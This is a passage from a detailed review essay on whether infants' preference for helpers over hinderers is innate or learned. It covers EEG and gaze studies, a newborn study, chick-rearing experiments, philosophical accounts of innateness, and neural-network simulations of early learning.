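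As a group, the children did not reach for the helper more often than for the hinderer. But those who chose the helper tended to show a different pattern of Nc responses to pictures of good and bad acts, and these responses were also related to their parents' sensitivity to injustice. Neuroscience News' *Infants' Moral Development Affected by Parents' Views on Justice* quotes a summary in which parental values "influenced" the brain responses, but the study found only a correlation. With 25 children, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the correlations detected in studies this small tend to be overestimates.

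Tan and Hamlin found the same asymmetry at 6 months. During the push, scores averaged 0.07 for helping and −0.03 for hindering. Twelve-month-olds showed no difference, although they were closer in age to Cowell and Decety's children. Soleimani and colleagues found no difference in the box scene at either age. In the table, a dash means the study used other measures.

| Study | Infants | Scene | P400 | Frontal asymmetry |
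|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gredebäck and colleagues | 14 at 6 months | Hill | Larger for the helper | – |
| Cowell and Decety | 25 at 12 to 24 months | Hill | – | More approach during helping |
| Tan and Hamlin | 42 at 6 months, 32 at 12 months | Hill | Larger for the hinderer | More approach during helping, at 6 months only |
| Licht and colleagues | 6 months | Box | No difference | – |
| Soleimani and colleagues | 36 at 6 months, 37 at 12 months | Box | Larger for the hinderer | No difference |

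Frontal asymmetry is also harder to interpret than the response to still pictures, because infants are watching different movements when researchers record it. Eye movements produce electrical signals that are strongest at the front of the head, and the climber ends up on opposite sides of the screen in the two films. Tan and Hamlin removed signals that their software identified as coming from the eyes or body movement. Twelve-month-olds watched the same films without showing the difference, so eye movements are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

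In a reaching test after the recordings, 15 of 38 six-month-olds and 11 of 24 twelve-month-olds chose the helper. Tan and Hamlin doubt that the test was reliable, because it began only after the infants had stopped paying attention to the pictures, and many were fussy. The choices therefore may not show that infants recognised the helper without liking it. Among the 12-month-olds, those whose brain activity suggested a stronger tendency to approach after they watched helping were less likely to choose the helper (correlation −0.59), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

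### Looking at the top of the hill

An infant's eye movements may show whether it has worked out where the climber is trying to go. In *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy* (2021), Tan and Hamlin used a camera to track the gaze of 34 five-month-olds. The infants watched six films of the hill scene, saw the helper and hinderer side by side for 30 seconds, and then repeated the whole sequence. The climber did not bounce in these films either.

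Across both tests, exactly half the infants looked longer at the helper. In the second test, after all 12 films, the infants looked at the helper for an average of 4.4 seconds and the hinderer for 3.4, but Tan and Hamlin had not planned to analyse that test separately.

Infants whose gaze moved more often between the climber and the summit during the climber's own attempts had a stronger preference for the helper (correlation 0.46). Total time looking at the summit correlated slightly more strongly with the preference (0.52), although the researchers had not preregistered that analysis. In the tests, the 18 infants who looked at the summit at all spent 56% of their looking time on the helper.

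This fits Hamlin's earlier finding that infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill. Perhaps only some 5-month-olds understood the climber's goal and so could tell who was helping.

A simple liking for upward movement is a less likely explanation. Infants with that liking should also have watched the helper more as it moved up, but the time they spent watching it move up had little relation to their preference (0.17). General attentiveness does not easily explain the result either, because total time watching the films was unrelated to preference.

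However, infants may have looked at the summit because the hinderer always came from there, which they could have learned after a film or two. The tracker also registered their gaze only 47% of the time on average, so some infants who seemed never to look at the summit may have done so when it wasn't registering their gaze. Tan and Hamlin found no relation between tracking quality and their main measures, but they examined 21 correlations with preference, of which about one should be significant by chance. The correlation with total time looking at the summit would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the preregistered one would not.

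Cowell and Decety's older children watched the helper more than the climber during helping, and watched the hinderer and climber equally during hindering. Tan and Hamlin's infants instead watched both characters equally during helping, but watched the climber more than the hinderer during hindering. The infants may have felt concern for the climber or been avoiding the hinderer.

Tan and Hamlin also measured the infants' pupils as a sign of arousal. The pupils were 0.23 millimetres wider than before the film as the helper left, compared with 0.06 millimetres wider as the hinderer left. The effect was large (0.88 standard deviations), but pupil size did not predict which character an infant preferred. Tan and Hamlin very tentatively suggest that infants briefly lost interest as the hinderer left.

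Movement could also explain the difference in pupil size, because the helper leaves downhill and the hinderer leaves uphill. Kassecker and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of 18-month-olds' reactions to harm by showing every child the same action.

### From telling characters apart to evaluating them

An infant who responds differently to the helper and the hinderer can tell them apart. The infant might do this by remembering which way each character moved, or by linking one of them with a pleasant event, without evaluating how either treated the climber. Showing pictures of the characters afterwards means that nothing moves during the recording, but the infant can still remember the movement. Inanimate controls test whether that memory is enough to produce the different responses. Of the studies in the table, only the smallest is known to have used such a control for the P400.

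A stronger test would record the P400 after the scene with the lion and the elephants. If the P400 differed between the two elephants only when the elephants had seen the lion choose a toy, neither movement nor a simple link between the lion and its toy would explain the difference.

Brain responses would also be easier to interpret if they predicted how infants later behave. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* describes a suitable design, in which researchers measured 7-month-olds' attention and brain responses to fearful, angry and happy faces, then gave the same children two helping tasks at 14 months. They measured the brain responses with near-infrared light, which locates brain activity better than EEG does. Another study that used this method, cited by Tan and Hamlin, found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was related to infants' preference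 for people who had smiled at them over people who had frowned. However, those infants were responding to how people had treated them, not a third party.

Small samples make even the existing comparisons uncertain. In the study by Gredebäck and colleagues, the difference between the characters accounted for 29% of the variation in the P400 that other factors left unexplained. In Tan and Hamlin's larger study, it accounted for 7%. With 14 infants, a difference must account for at least 26% of this variation to reach significance. A study of that size would therefore detect an effect like Tan and Hamlin's about one time in seven, and would greatly overestimate its size when it did.

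Researchers can also choose which electrodes, time windows and infants to include. Tan and Hamlin limited this freedom by preregistering their main measures, but they compared frontal asymmetry in four phases of the films at two ages. Their result for the push at 6 months would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for eight comparisons. Infants who will wear an electrode net and watch dozens of pictures may not be typical. Soleimani and colleagues kept 73 infants and excluded 106.

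Even a reliable response to helping would not show whether infants had learned to distinguish the characters. Learning changes the brain, so the association account also predicts different responses to the helper and the hinderer. Some evidence suggests that the P400 depends on what infants can do. Bakker, Daum and colleagues (2015), in *Neural correlates of action perception at the onset of functional grasping*, found that at 6 months the P400 differed between whole-hand grasps that suited an object and those that did not. At 5 months it differed in infants who could already make such grasps. It did not differ between suitable and unsuitable precision grasps, which infants of this age cannot make. Practice may have produced the response, or brain development may bring the response and the ability to grasp at about the same time.

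## Tests of newborn babies and newly hatched chicks

Testing babies in their first week limits the influence of learning. With some animals, researchers can control everything a newborn sees before the test.

### Five-day-olds and two looping films

Until recently, the youngest babies in studies of helping and hindering were 3 months old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 90 babies with an average age of five days during a check-up at a hospital in Catania, Sicily.

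Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen. Two films played side by side for a minute, each repeating about every seven seconds. The films then swapped sides and played for another minute. A coder who did not know which film was on which side measured how long the baby looked at each.

The characters were grey balls without faces. In the approach and avoidance films, one ball moved a little way towards the other and back, twice. The other ball then either moved close to it or came part of the way and backed off. The helping and hindering films showed a simplified hill scene, in which the protagonist started halfway up the slope and tried to climb twice before the other ball pushed it up or down.

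Eighteen babies saw each pair of films. For each pair, another 18 saw an inanimate control, in which one of the balls never moved by itself. The researchers later repeated the helping and hindering films with 18 new babies, following a preregistered plan.

| Films | Both balls move by themselves | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
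|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | Yes | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Approach and avoidance | No | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | Yes | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | No | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering (repeat) | Yes | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

The babies looked longer at approach and helping when both balls moved by themselves, but had no reliable overall preference in the inanimate controls. Of the 36 babies who saw real helping and hindering, 28 looked longer at helping, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one in 800 experiments. The researchers excluded 27 other babies, 17 of them for looking almost entirely at one side of the screen, but they had set the exclusion rules in advance.

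They had also hoped to repeat the inanimate control, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns. The repeat therefore confirms that babies at this hospital looked longer at helping, but it does not show that they did so because the protagonist seemed to be an agent. All the babies were White and had Italian parents. No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication.

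### What the newborns may have noticed

When Geraci and colleagues first showed babies the helping and hindering films, nearly all of the difference in looking time came from the first minute. Babies looked at helping for 27.5 seconds and hindering for 12.8 in that minute, but for 18.1 and 17.2 seconds in the second. The article reports an effect size of 5.17 standard deviations for the first-minute difference, although its figures imply about 1.2. In the repeat, the preference for helping was about equally strong in both minutes, so the earlier fading may have been due to chance.

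The control group's behaviour is more puzzling. These babies looked longer at the downward push (22.8 seconds) than at the upward one (12.9) in the first minute and had no reliable preference in the second. Geraci and colleagues take the lack of an overall preference as evidence that newborns were not responding to simple features of the films. But if the first-minute preference was real, something about the downward push attracted babies even though it hindered nobody.

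That preference counts against one alternative explanation. Young (2025) suggested in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that babies might watch the helping film because a ball going up a slope seems to defy gravity. In that case, babies in the control group should have preferred the upward push too. Young replies that the control group spent less time looking at the films overall, which could have affected the result. However, they looked for 69 seconds in total, compared with 76 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

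Direction of movement is harder to rule out as an explanation. As in the original hill scene, the helper moves the same way as the protagonist and the hinderer moves against it. In the inanimate control, the protagonist doesn't attempt anything, which removes both its goal and any match between its direction and the other ball's. A newborn that just liked to see things move the same way would therefore prefer helping to hindering, but have no reason to prefer either film in the control.

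A liking for shared direction has some independent support. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* cites evidence that very young infants prefer movements that are perfectly coordinated, for example with their own. But the balls on the slope took turns, so this evidence is only loosely relevant. Such a liking also doesn't explain the results of the approach films, in which the balls move towards each other. In those films, babies might have been interested in how one ball responded to the other.

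Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may have been responding to social features of this kind and leave open whether the preference is social or moral. They point out that acting for someone and acting like someone usually occur together in any film simple enough for a newborn. In a conference abstract of the same study, Geraci, Surian and Hamlin (2025) were less cautious and described the findings as significant support for an evolutionary basis of parts of the human moral sense.

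The article also suggests how newborns could tell the films apart. Parts of the brain's visual system respond to whether two bodies face each other, which one is acting on the other, and whether it is helping or hindering. If these areas already work this way at birth, a newborn could distinguish helping from hindering without inferring what the protagonist wants. The response would be unlearned, but it would require much less understanding than nativists usually attribute to infants who choose the helper.

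It would not necessarily involve liking the helper either. Geraci and colleagues measured how long babies watched each event, whereas earlier researchers tested which character infants preferred afterwards. All the balls were the same grey, so the newborns could not have recognised the helper if they had seen it again. Young points out that babies might also watch one ball approach another because it looks threatening. The newborn study is therefore evidence that babies pay more attention to helping, but not yet evidence of social evaluation.

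### Five days of experience

Geraci and colleagues think the babies were extremely unlikely to have ever seen anything like the helping and hindering films. A fetus can learn sounds and tastes, but not what helping looks like. After birth, people approach babies to cuddle and feed them, but also to prick their heels for blood tests, so being approached is not reliably pleasant. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin adds that five-day-olds sleep a lot and see poorly at a distance, so they could hardly have followed an act of helping unless it happened right in front of them.

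*Rethinking the study of newborn sociality* challenges the common assumption that newborns' behaviour is largely independent of experience. Newborns need almost constant contact with other people, which gives them many opportunities to learn. This matters more for the approach films than for the helping films. A baby might learn within days that a face coming closer often means milk. It is much harder to see how feeding and cuddling could teach a baby to prefer an upward push to a downward one, and only when the ball has appeared to try to climb. If learning explains that preference, the babies probably learned something simpler about movement.

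### Hatching chicks in the dark

In controlled rearing, researchers decide what an animal experiences before they test it. They can hatch a chick in darkness, for example, but they cannot ethically keep a human baby from seeing other people. Chicks also suit this method because they can walk towards what they prefer soon after hatching. If a chick prefers one of the first two things it ever sees, it cannot have learned that preference from visual experience.

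Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, used animations of a few points of light, placed as if on the body and limbs of a walking hen. Chicks hatched in the dark preferred to approach this pattern. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes the alternatives: points moving in arbitrary directions and a single frame of the hen sliding along the screen.

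The chicks were just as willing to approach points that moved like a cat, a potential predator. Naive chicks also approach stuffed heads, and according to *The Evolution of Social Orienting* this preference extends to the heads of ducks and polecats. Vallortigara and colleagues think the predisposition guides a chick towards moving animals in general so that it can learn what its mother looks like. Newborn babies' interest in helping could similarly be a broad attraction to certain movements, and experience could later teach them who is helpful.

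Two later studies come closer to social evaluation because they showed chicks a pair of agents interacting. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, tested 240 chicks within hours of hatching. Each chick had developed in its own dark box. It then spent 30 minutes in an arena with a screen at either end. One screen showed two point-light hens walking face to face, and the other showed them back to back.

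The 129 females spent more time near the facing pair, but the effect was small (0.2 standard deviations). The 111 males had no preference. Of all the chicks, 52% went to the facing pair first, which is close to chance. Zanon and colleagues argue that the sex difference reflects the social meaning of the display, because hens are more sociable than cocks. They also describe a simpler mechanism based on chicks' tendency to line up with the direction in which a point-light figure is walking. A chick that follows either hen in a facing pair moves towards the other hen, while a chick that follows a hen in the other pair moves away from both. A chick could therefore end up near the facing hens without recognising that they were interacting.

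The other study is closer to the experiments with hinderers. De Roni, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*, showed chicks two coloured squares for 90 minutes. One square repeatedly hit and pushed the other. In a control film, the squares hit each other equally often. After a rest in the dark, each chick had six minutes to approach either square.

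De Roni and colleagues found no preference in their main analysis, which they had fixed in advance. A score of 0.5 meant equal time near both squares, and 1 meant all the time near the victim. Males averaged 0.56 and females 0.49. In the control condition, the corresponding scores for a square that was not a victim were 0.57 for males and 0.44 for females. The researchers tested 421 chicks but analysed only 214, excluding most of the others because they never left the starting corner.

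In an additional analysis, chicks preferred the victim when it was on the right of the screen (0.62) but not on the left (0.46). De Roni and colleagues suggest that the left half of a chick's brain, which receives information from the right eye, may be better at distinguishing familiar individuals. But chicks generally favoured the right side, which would raise the score of any square shown there. The preference was stronger than in the control condition, but the researchers had not planned this comparison and did not record which eye the chicks used.

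In their article on newborns, Geraci and colleagues cite this experiment as suggesting that inexperienced female chicks may avoid an aggressor. The experiment's planned analysis does not support this for either sex, and De Roni and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm an innate ability to distinguish the two roles.

### What a bird can show about a baby

If a chick that had never seen another animal preferred helpers to hinderers, this would show that a vertebrate brain can develop the preference without visual experience. It would not show that human brains do, because birds and mammals may have evolved similar preferences independently after their ancestors separated more than 300 million years ago. If the chick had no such preference, this would not show that babies must learn it, since humans depend on cooperation in ways that chickens do not.

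Hatching chicks in the dark is also an imperfect control. The eggs in the study of aggression hatched together in one machine, so the chicks may have heard and touched each other. Light before hatching affects how the two halves of a chick's brain develop, and De Roni and colleagues acknowledge that keeping eggs in darkness might weaken the ability they wanted to test.

Chicks' social preferences can also change within days. In *Here I am, why don’t you answer me?*, chicks had no preference between a familiar and an unfamiliar companion on their second day, but preferred the unfamiliar one on their fourth. The researchers attribute such preferences partly to how companions respond. Chicks develop much faster than babies, so this is weak evidence about what a human could learn in five days. But it shows why researchers test chicks at first sight.

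Neither study of interacting agents included a helper. Researchers could show the newborns' films to chicks hatched in separate dark boxes. They could also raise some chicks with films in which agents that move together later peck each other, to see whether that experience reverses any preference.

### Newborns succeed where older infants fail

If five-day-olds already preferred helpers, older infants should readily choose them. Yet in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the ManyBabies 4 study, infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months chose the helper only about half the time. *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*, from Neuroscience News, said this suggests that infants under ten months cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. But a reaching test cannot establish that, since infants may tell the two events apart without preferring either character.

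Both results could therefore be correct. Newborns may find helping more interesting to watch, while older infants, who have to remember the characters and then choose one, may have no preference between them. But older infants in the hill scene looked about equally long after helping and hindering, so the newborns' greater interest in helping would have to fade with age or appear only when both events are on screen at once.

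Some early responses fade. In 1991, Johnson and colleagues described how newborns follow face-like patterns with their eyes, a tendency that later declines. De Roni and colleagues describe a finding that 8-month-olds looked longer at an agent that approached others than at one that pushed others away, but 4-month-olds did not. This would fit a similar decline in early responses to social events. Such a decline would fit less well with the 3-month-olds who looked longer at the helper in the hill scene, although those groups were small.

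Defenders of an early preference for helpers can also question the reaching test. Woo and colleagues point out that infants make a single choice, usually in front of an unfamiliar experimenter, whereas looking gives a continuous measure and does not require a stranger. They add that ManyBabies 4 took place soon after the pandemic lockdowns, when infants may have been unusually wary of new people. In the podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (It's Innate, 2026), Hamlin said she had recently had trouble replicating classic findings in the laboratory but not online. This fits the idea that unfamiliar surroundings matter, but it fits the lockdown explanation less easily unless her laboratory studies also date from that period.

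In Hamlin's gaze study, older infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, but the balls shown to newborns had no eyes. Newborns may be able to recognise the climber's goal from movement alone, or they may have only been following the direction of movement. If they were only following direction, they should look just as long at a ball that copies the climber's ascent without helping as at one that pushes the climber to the top.

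## Whether early onset shows that a capacity is innate

Nativists value results from newborns and 3-month-olds because babies that young seem to have had no time to learn. In *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, Rottman and Young cite the helper experiments as evidence that moral concepts emerge "in the absence of relevant experiences". They conclude that babies are born with moral intuitions much as they are born with taste buds, and that culture then adjusts what the intuitions respond to. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a "poverty of the stimulus" argument. The best-known example is the claim that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language by general-purpose learning.

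### How much experience is too little

The philosopher Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, gives the argument in general terms. Applied to helpers, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Infants prefer helpers by age t.
2. Before age t, they have had too little relevant experience to learn the preference.
3. Therefore they did not learn it.

The failed replications have already put the first premise in doubt for the hill scene. But even if every laboratory found the preference at 3 months, that alone would not show where it came from. The argument also needs the second premise, which compares how much experience a baby has had with how much a learner would need. A baby's age is only a rough guide to how much experience the baby has had, and is no guide to how much a learner would need.

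Nobody knows how many examples a baby needs to learn from, so it is unclear whether a 3-month-old has had enough time to learn. To use made-up but realistic figures, a 3-month-old who has been awake for nine hours a day and helped once an hour has been helped about 800 times. In the simple network described earlier, the link between moving together and interacting was nearly at full strength after twenty events. A baby who learned at that rate would need two or three days, but one who needed 5,000 examples would not have had time.

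Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, add that nativists have to show that general-purpose learning could not have produced the result from the available input. Showing that children know more than they have experienced is not enough, because all learning goes beyond experience. For example, someone who has eaten a few curries can recognise a new one, but this is not taken as evidence of an inborn system for recognising curry.

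One of their examples comes from language, and it hardly depends on the child's age. Some English-speaking children go through a stage of asking questions such as "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" Adults don't talk like this, so the children cannot be copying them. Yet the children add the extra word only in places where German allows one. General-purpose learning cannot easily explain why their mistakes follow the rules of a language they have never heard.

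The nearest equivalent for helpers may be the finding that 4.5-month-olds preferred a puppet that took a ball from a hinderer. Few babies can have seen many such scenes, so this result would support the second premise better than the babies' age does, if independent laboratories confirmed it.

### Learned by birth, unlearned at puberty

Babies can learn a preference before they are born. In 1980, DeCasper and Fifer let babies less than three days old choose between recordings of their mother and another woman by changing the rhythm of their sucking. The babies sucked in the rhythm that played their mother's voice. DeCasper and Spence later found that newborns preferred a story their mothers had read aloud in the last weeks of pregnancy. A preference for one particular story could not have evolved, so the babies must have learned it in the womb.

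A trait can appear late without being learned. Puberty arrives more than ten years after birth, and nobody learns it. The same can be true of behaviour. In the 1930s Grohmann reared young pigeons in narrow tubes that kept them from moving their wings. When he released them, they flew about as well as pigeons of the same age that had spent weeks flapping their wings in what would have looked like practice.

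Grohmann's experiment was informative because the pigeons lacked practice, and their age did not matter. Margolis and Laurence describe a similar experiment by Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When he eventually gave them nuts, they made the usual digging and burying movements, even on a hard floor, where they went through the motions of patting down earth.

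Early onset can still be evidence that a capacity is innate. Suppose the nativist account gives a 50% chance of finding a preference for helpers at birth, since an unlearned preference might take time to mature, and the learning account gives a 10% chance. Finding the preference would then favour the nativist account by 5 to 1, while finding no preference would favour the learning account by only 1.8 to 1 (90% against 50%). If both accounts give an 80% chance of finding the preference at 10 months, finding it at that age favours neither.

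The 10% figure is the second premise in another form, because it depends on how much a baby could have learned in a few days. If newborns could have learned to like things that move in the same direction, and that preference was enough to produce the result, the figure might be 40%, and the same finding would favour nativism by only 1.25 to 1.

### Three meanings of "innate"

Nativists and their opponents both accept that babies need some unlearned structure in order to learn. Margolis and Laurence therefore see the dispute as one about how many specialised learning systems people have. Nativists think there are many, each suited to a subject such as faces or language, while their opponents think a few general systems do nearly all the learning. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, takes the second view of morality, arguing that general learning with revisable priors may be enough without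 an innate moral faculty. He adds that even with such a faculty, a child would still need general learning to work out from experience when to apply it.

A baby could also learn to like helpers through a system specialised for social life. A nativist would then be right that the system is innate, although the preference would be learned. Whether the preference also counts as innate depends on the definition of "innate", and philosophers have offered several.

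The definition closest to "not learned" is psychological primitiveness, which Khalidi traces to Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels. A trait is innate in this sense if psychology cannot explain how a person acquired it. Biologists may be able to describe how the brain grows the necessary connections, but the explanation does not involve anything the person perceived, inferred or remembered. By this definition alone, knowledge of Latin acquired by taking a pill would count as innate, so Samuels also requires that people acquire the trait in the normal course of development.

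By this definition, the preference for helpers is not innate if babies generalise it from being helped or learn it by watching which agents move together. It could still have an innate component. In Benton and Lapan's account, for example, babies learn which movements go with company but may not have to learn to like company.

André Ariew instead defines innateness as canalisation. As Khalidi summarises it, a trait is canalised to the degree that its development is insensitive to a range of environments. The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. If the sides are steep, the ball still reaches the usual place after a knock. A trait may be well protected against poor food but not against isolation. Ariew agrees with critics that no trait is the product of genes alone, but he does not accept that scientists should therefore stop calling traits innate.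 A canalised trait still needs an environment, but it can develop in many different ones.

A learned preference for helpers could be highly canalised, because babies everywhere depend on other people's help and might all learn to like those who give it. The attachment studies suggest that what infants expect of a mother is less canalised, but they did not test the choice between a helper and a hinderer.

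In a third sense, "innate" just means typical of the species. Typicality is a poor test of whether a trait is learned. Almost every adult knows that water is wet, but people learn this, and red-green colour blindness is unlearned but affects only a minority. The preference for helpers may not even be typical, since at best about two in three infants choose the helper. All infants might share a weak preference and reach for the other puppet a third of the time, or some might have a strong preference and others none. Experimenters could find out by giving each infant several choices, but most give only one.

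Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, objects that the ordinary idea of innateness treats three different properties as one. People call a trait innate if it is hard to change, if it is typical of the species, or if it seems to be what the organism is designed to have. In a 2009 study, Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist asked people about birds whose songs had different combinations of these properties. Each property affected how willing people were to call the song innate. The developmental biologist Patrick Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli made a similar objection in 2006, after examining candidate meanings of innateness. The handbook chapter *Innateness* counts more than two dozen of these. Bateson and Mameli pointed out that scientists often assume that the properties occur together, although nobody has properly tested this.

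People seem to assume very readily that an animal will develop the traits typical of its species wherever it grows up. Samuels describes research in which adults imagined a cow that had grown up among pigs and took it for granted that the cow would moo. They were right about mooing, but the same reasoning would be wrong about which language a child brought up in another country will speak.

Cain replies that so many leading researchers use the concept of innateness that they are unlikely to be confused about it. This is a weak defence because, if Griffiths is right, experts will find the word as natural as everyone else does. A better defence is to say which property one means. If every baby learns to like helpers from being picked up when it cries, the preference is canalised and typical but not primitive. If the preference develops without learning but neglect destroys it, it is primitive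 but not well canalised. Hamlin's original claim that the moral core emerges without specific experience is mainly about primitiveness, so evidence that infants everywhere share the preference would not be enough to support it.

### Prinz's case against innate morality

The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that any of this shows morality is innate. In *Is Morality Innate?*, he counts a trait as innate if it is acquired through mechanisms dedicated to that trait. These mechanisms can be flexible. For example, a starling can learn the songs of many other birds, but its ability has an innate basis because it uses a system that evolved for learning songs.

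Prinz contrasts the starling with performing fleas, which appear to throw a ball to each other. Their trainer has coated the ball with a chemical that fleas dislike, and each flea is getting rid of it. This reaction evolved to protect fleas from harmful substances, and the game of catch is a by-product. Prinz thinks morality is a by-product too. People get angry when someone frustrates them, find other people's distress unpleasant and enjoy company, all for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Parents and societies then turn these feelings into rules by punishing some kinds of behaviour.

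Prinz also separates good behaviour from moral judgement. A bee that dies defending its colony, for example, has not judged that it ought to do so. In his view, someone who thinks an act is wrong must be disposed to blame others for doing it and to feel guilt or shame about doing it themselves. Babies who avoid the hinderer might meet the first condition, if avoidance counts as blame, but the experiments do not test whether they would feel bad about hindering someone.

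Prinz accepts that a good poverty of the stimulus argument would make a strong case for nativism, but he has not found one for morality. Susan Dwyer had argued that children between 2 and 3 distinguish moral rules from conventions although nobody explains the difference to them. Prinz answers that adults show them the difference all the time. At a party with four children of about 18 months, he noticed that parents reacted angrily and demanded an apology when one child hurt another, but not when a child was merely bad-mannered. He challenges nativists to find something that children work out without enough instruction to have learned it.

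The helper experiments seem to answer this challenge. A 6-month-old has never been scolded for blocking someone's way up a hill, so Prinz's explanation for toddlers cannot account for the baby's choice. He would have to say that the choice, like the fleas' game, is a by-product. For instance, babies might avoid the hinderer because they find the climber's failure unpleasant, which is close to what association theorists propose.

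Prinz's distinction between behaviour and judgement is less of a problem for nativists. Rosas (2012), in *Morality and the pro-social emotions*, accepts the distinction but doubts that it counts against nativism. A babbling baby has not said anything, but its babbling may still come from a system dedicated to speech. Similarly, a baby's liking for helpers could belong to a system dedicated to morality long before the child can judge that anything is wrong. After weighing Prinz's objections in *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) find little evidence for an inborn moral grammar, but they think the ease of moral learning suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for it. Prinz could allow for such preparation, since he thinks the starling's ability has an innate basis.

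Prinz also argues that a theory that uses only learning is simpler, because nativists already accept that people learn a great deal. Cain reports the reply that a mind without specialised parts would be an exception that needs explaining, since the rest of the body consists of specialised parts and spiders do not learn to spin webs. Neither argument provides much evidence about the preference for helpers in particular. To show that this preference is a by-product, Prinz's supporters would have to identify the mechanism that produces it and show that the mechanism has another function.

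### Tests that could separate the accounts

In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) base their case for innate concepts on seven arguments taken together. Deciding whether early social evaluation is innate or learned will probably also require several kinds of evidence, because supporters of either account can explain away most single results.

| Test | Nativist prediction | Learning prediction | Done so far |
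|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn babies | A preference at birth, unless it matures later | None, or only a response to simple features of movement | One hospital; babies looked longer at helping, but nobody tested whether they liked the helper |
| Rearing without the experience | The preference appears anyway | It does not appear, or appears late | Unethical with babies; chicks have seen aggressors and victims but no helpers |
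| Training that supplies or reverses the experience | Little effect on which character infants prefer | Earlier preference after training; preference for the hinderer after reversed training | Mittens training for understanding reaches; nothing for liking helpers |
| Variation across homes and cultures | Similar preferences wherever babies get ordinary care | Preferences that follow each baby's own experience | Small studies of attachment and culture; none measured how often babies are helped |
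| Identical movements, different intentions | Infants choose by intention once they can follow the show | No preference if they learn only about movement; the same choice as nativists predict if they learn about intentions | Several studies from about 8 months, mostly by Hamlin and her collaborators |
| Learning systems given only an infant's input | Failure without built-in knowledge of agents | Success with general-purpose learning | Comparisons with chicks on recognising objects; nothing on helpers |

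Depriving children of an experience is less informative than giving them the opposite one. In a small 1985 study, Main and George watched children aged 1 to 3 in day care. Most of those whose parents had not abused them comforted a crying child. None of the abused children did, and some became angry or hit the crying child. The abused children may have missed the chance to learn concern, or mistreatment may have damaged a concern that would otherwise have developed without learning. Giving babies the opposite experience avoids this ambiguity. If a baby came to prefer hinderers after playing happily with people who got in each other's way, the baby would have learned something specific, not just lost an ability.

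Tests that vary intention while keeping movement the same would provide better evidence about innateness if researchers could make them simple enough for babies a few weeks old, who have had less time than 8-month-olds to learn about intentions.

### Raising chicks and neural networks in the same world

Experiments with learning systems directly test the second premise, that babies have had too little experience by 3 months to learn a preference for helpers. If a general-purpose learner acquires the preference from what a baby has seen by that age, the premise is false, whether or not babies learn in the same way. If the learner fails, the support for nativism is less conclusive, because a different learner might succeed.

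Justin Wood and Samantha Wood, psychologists at Indiana University, have developed this method with newly hatched chicks. They hatch each chick in darkness, then move it to a chamber where screens show a single virtual object. Chicks raised this way can later recognise the object from angles they have never seen. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey and the Woods built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated chick around it. They used the images from its viewpoint to train neural networks that had no built-in knowledge of objects.

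The networks learned to represent images in similar ways if the simulated chick had seen them close together in time. This works because images seen a moment apart usually show the same object from slightly different angles. After training, the networks could also recognise the object from new angles. Seeing one object in an almost empty room was enough, although many researchers had thought that networks of this kind needed far more data than animals. Unlike the chicks, the networks had some help, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on their output to find out what they had learned.

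The Woods have also found an ability that does not seem to depend on what chicks see. In 2024, they and their colleagues, including Spelke and Ullman, reported raising chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of view reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, yet they behaved as if a hidden object stayed where it was, like chicks raised with normal objects. If they had learned from what they saw, they should have expected the opposite, so the researchers concluded that this understanding develops before hatching. Experiments that reverse normal experience can therefore provide strong evidence for nativism as well as for learning.

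Some of this work concerns social preferences. McGraw, Lee and Justin Wood (2024) put neural networks in control of simulated fish and raised them in virtual tanks. The fish learned by trial and error, rewarded only for satisfying their curiosity, yet they began to swim in groups and to favour fish like those they had grown up with. However, this preference for the familiar does not require a fish to notice how others treat each other.

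For human infants, researchers can use recordings from head-mounted cameras. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the network learned to match many words with the right pictures. Testing claims about 3-month-olds would require recordings from the first three months of life. Researchers would train a network on those recordings, then show it the hill scene and a control in which the climber has no goal.

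They would also have to decide what counts as liking the helper. A network trained only to predict what will happen next may distinguish the two characters, but nothing in its training would lead it to approach either. If the researchers rewarded it for reaching its own goals and it came to approach characters that help others, they would have shown that a preference for helpers can develop from self-interest and experience. If they rewarded it whenever any character reached a goal, they would have built in much of the preference they wanted to explain.

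## The evolutionary argument from choosing partners

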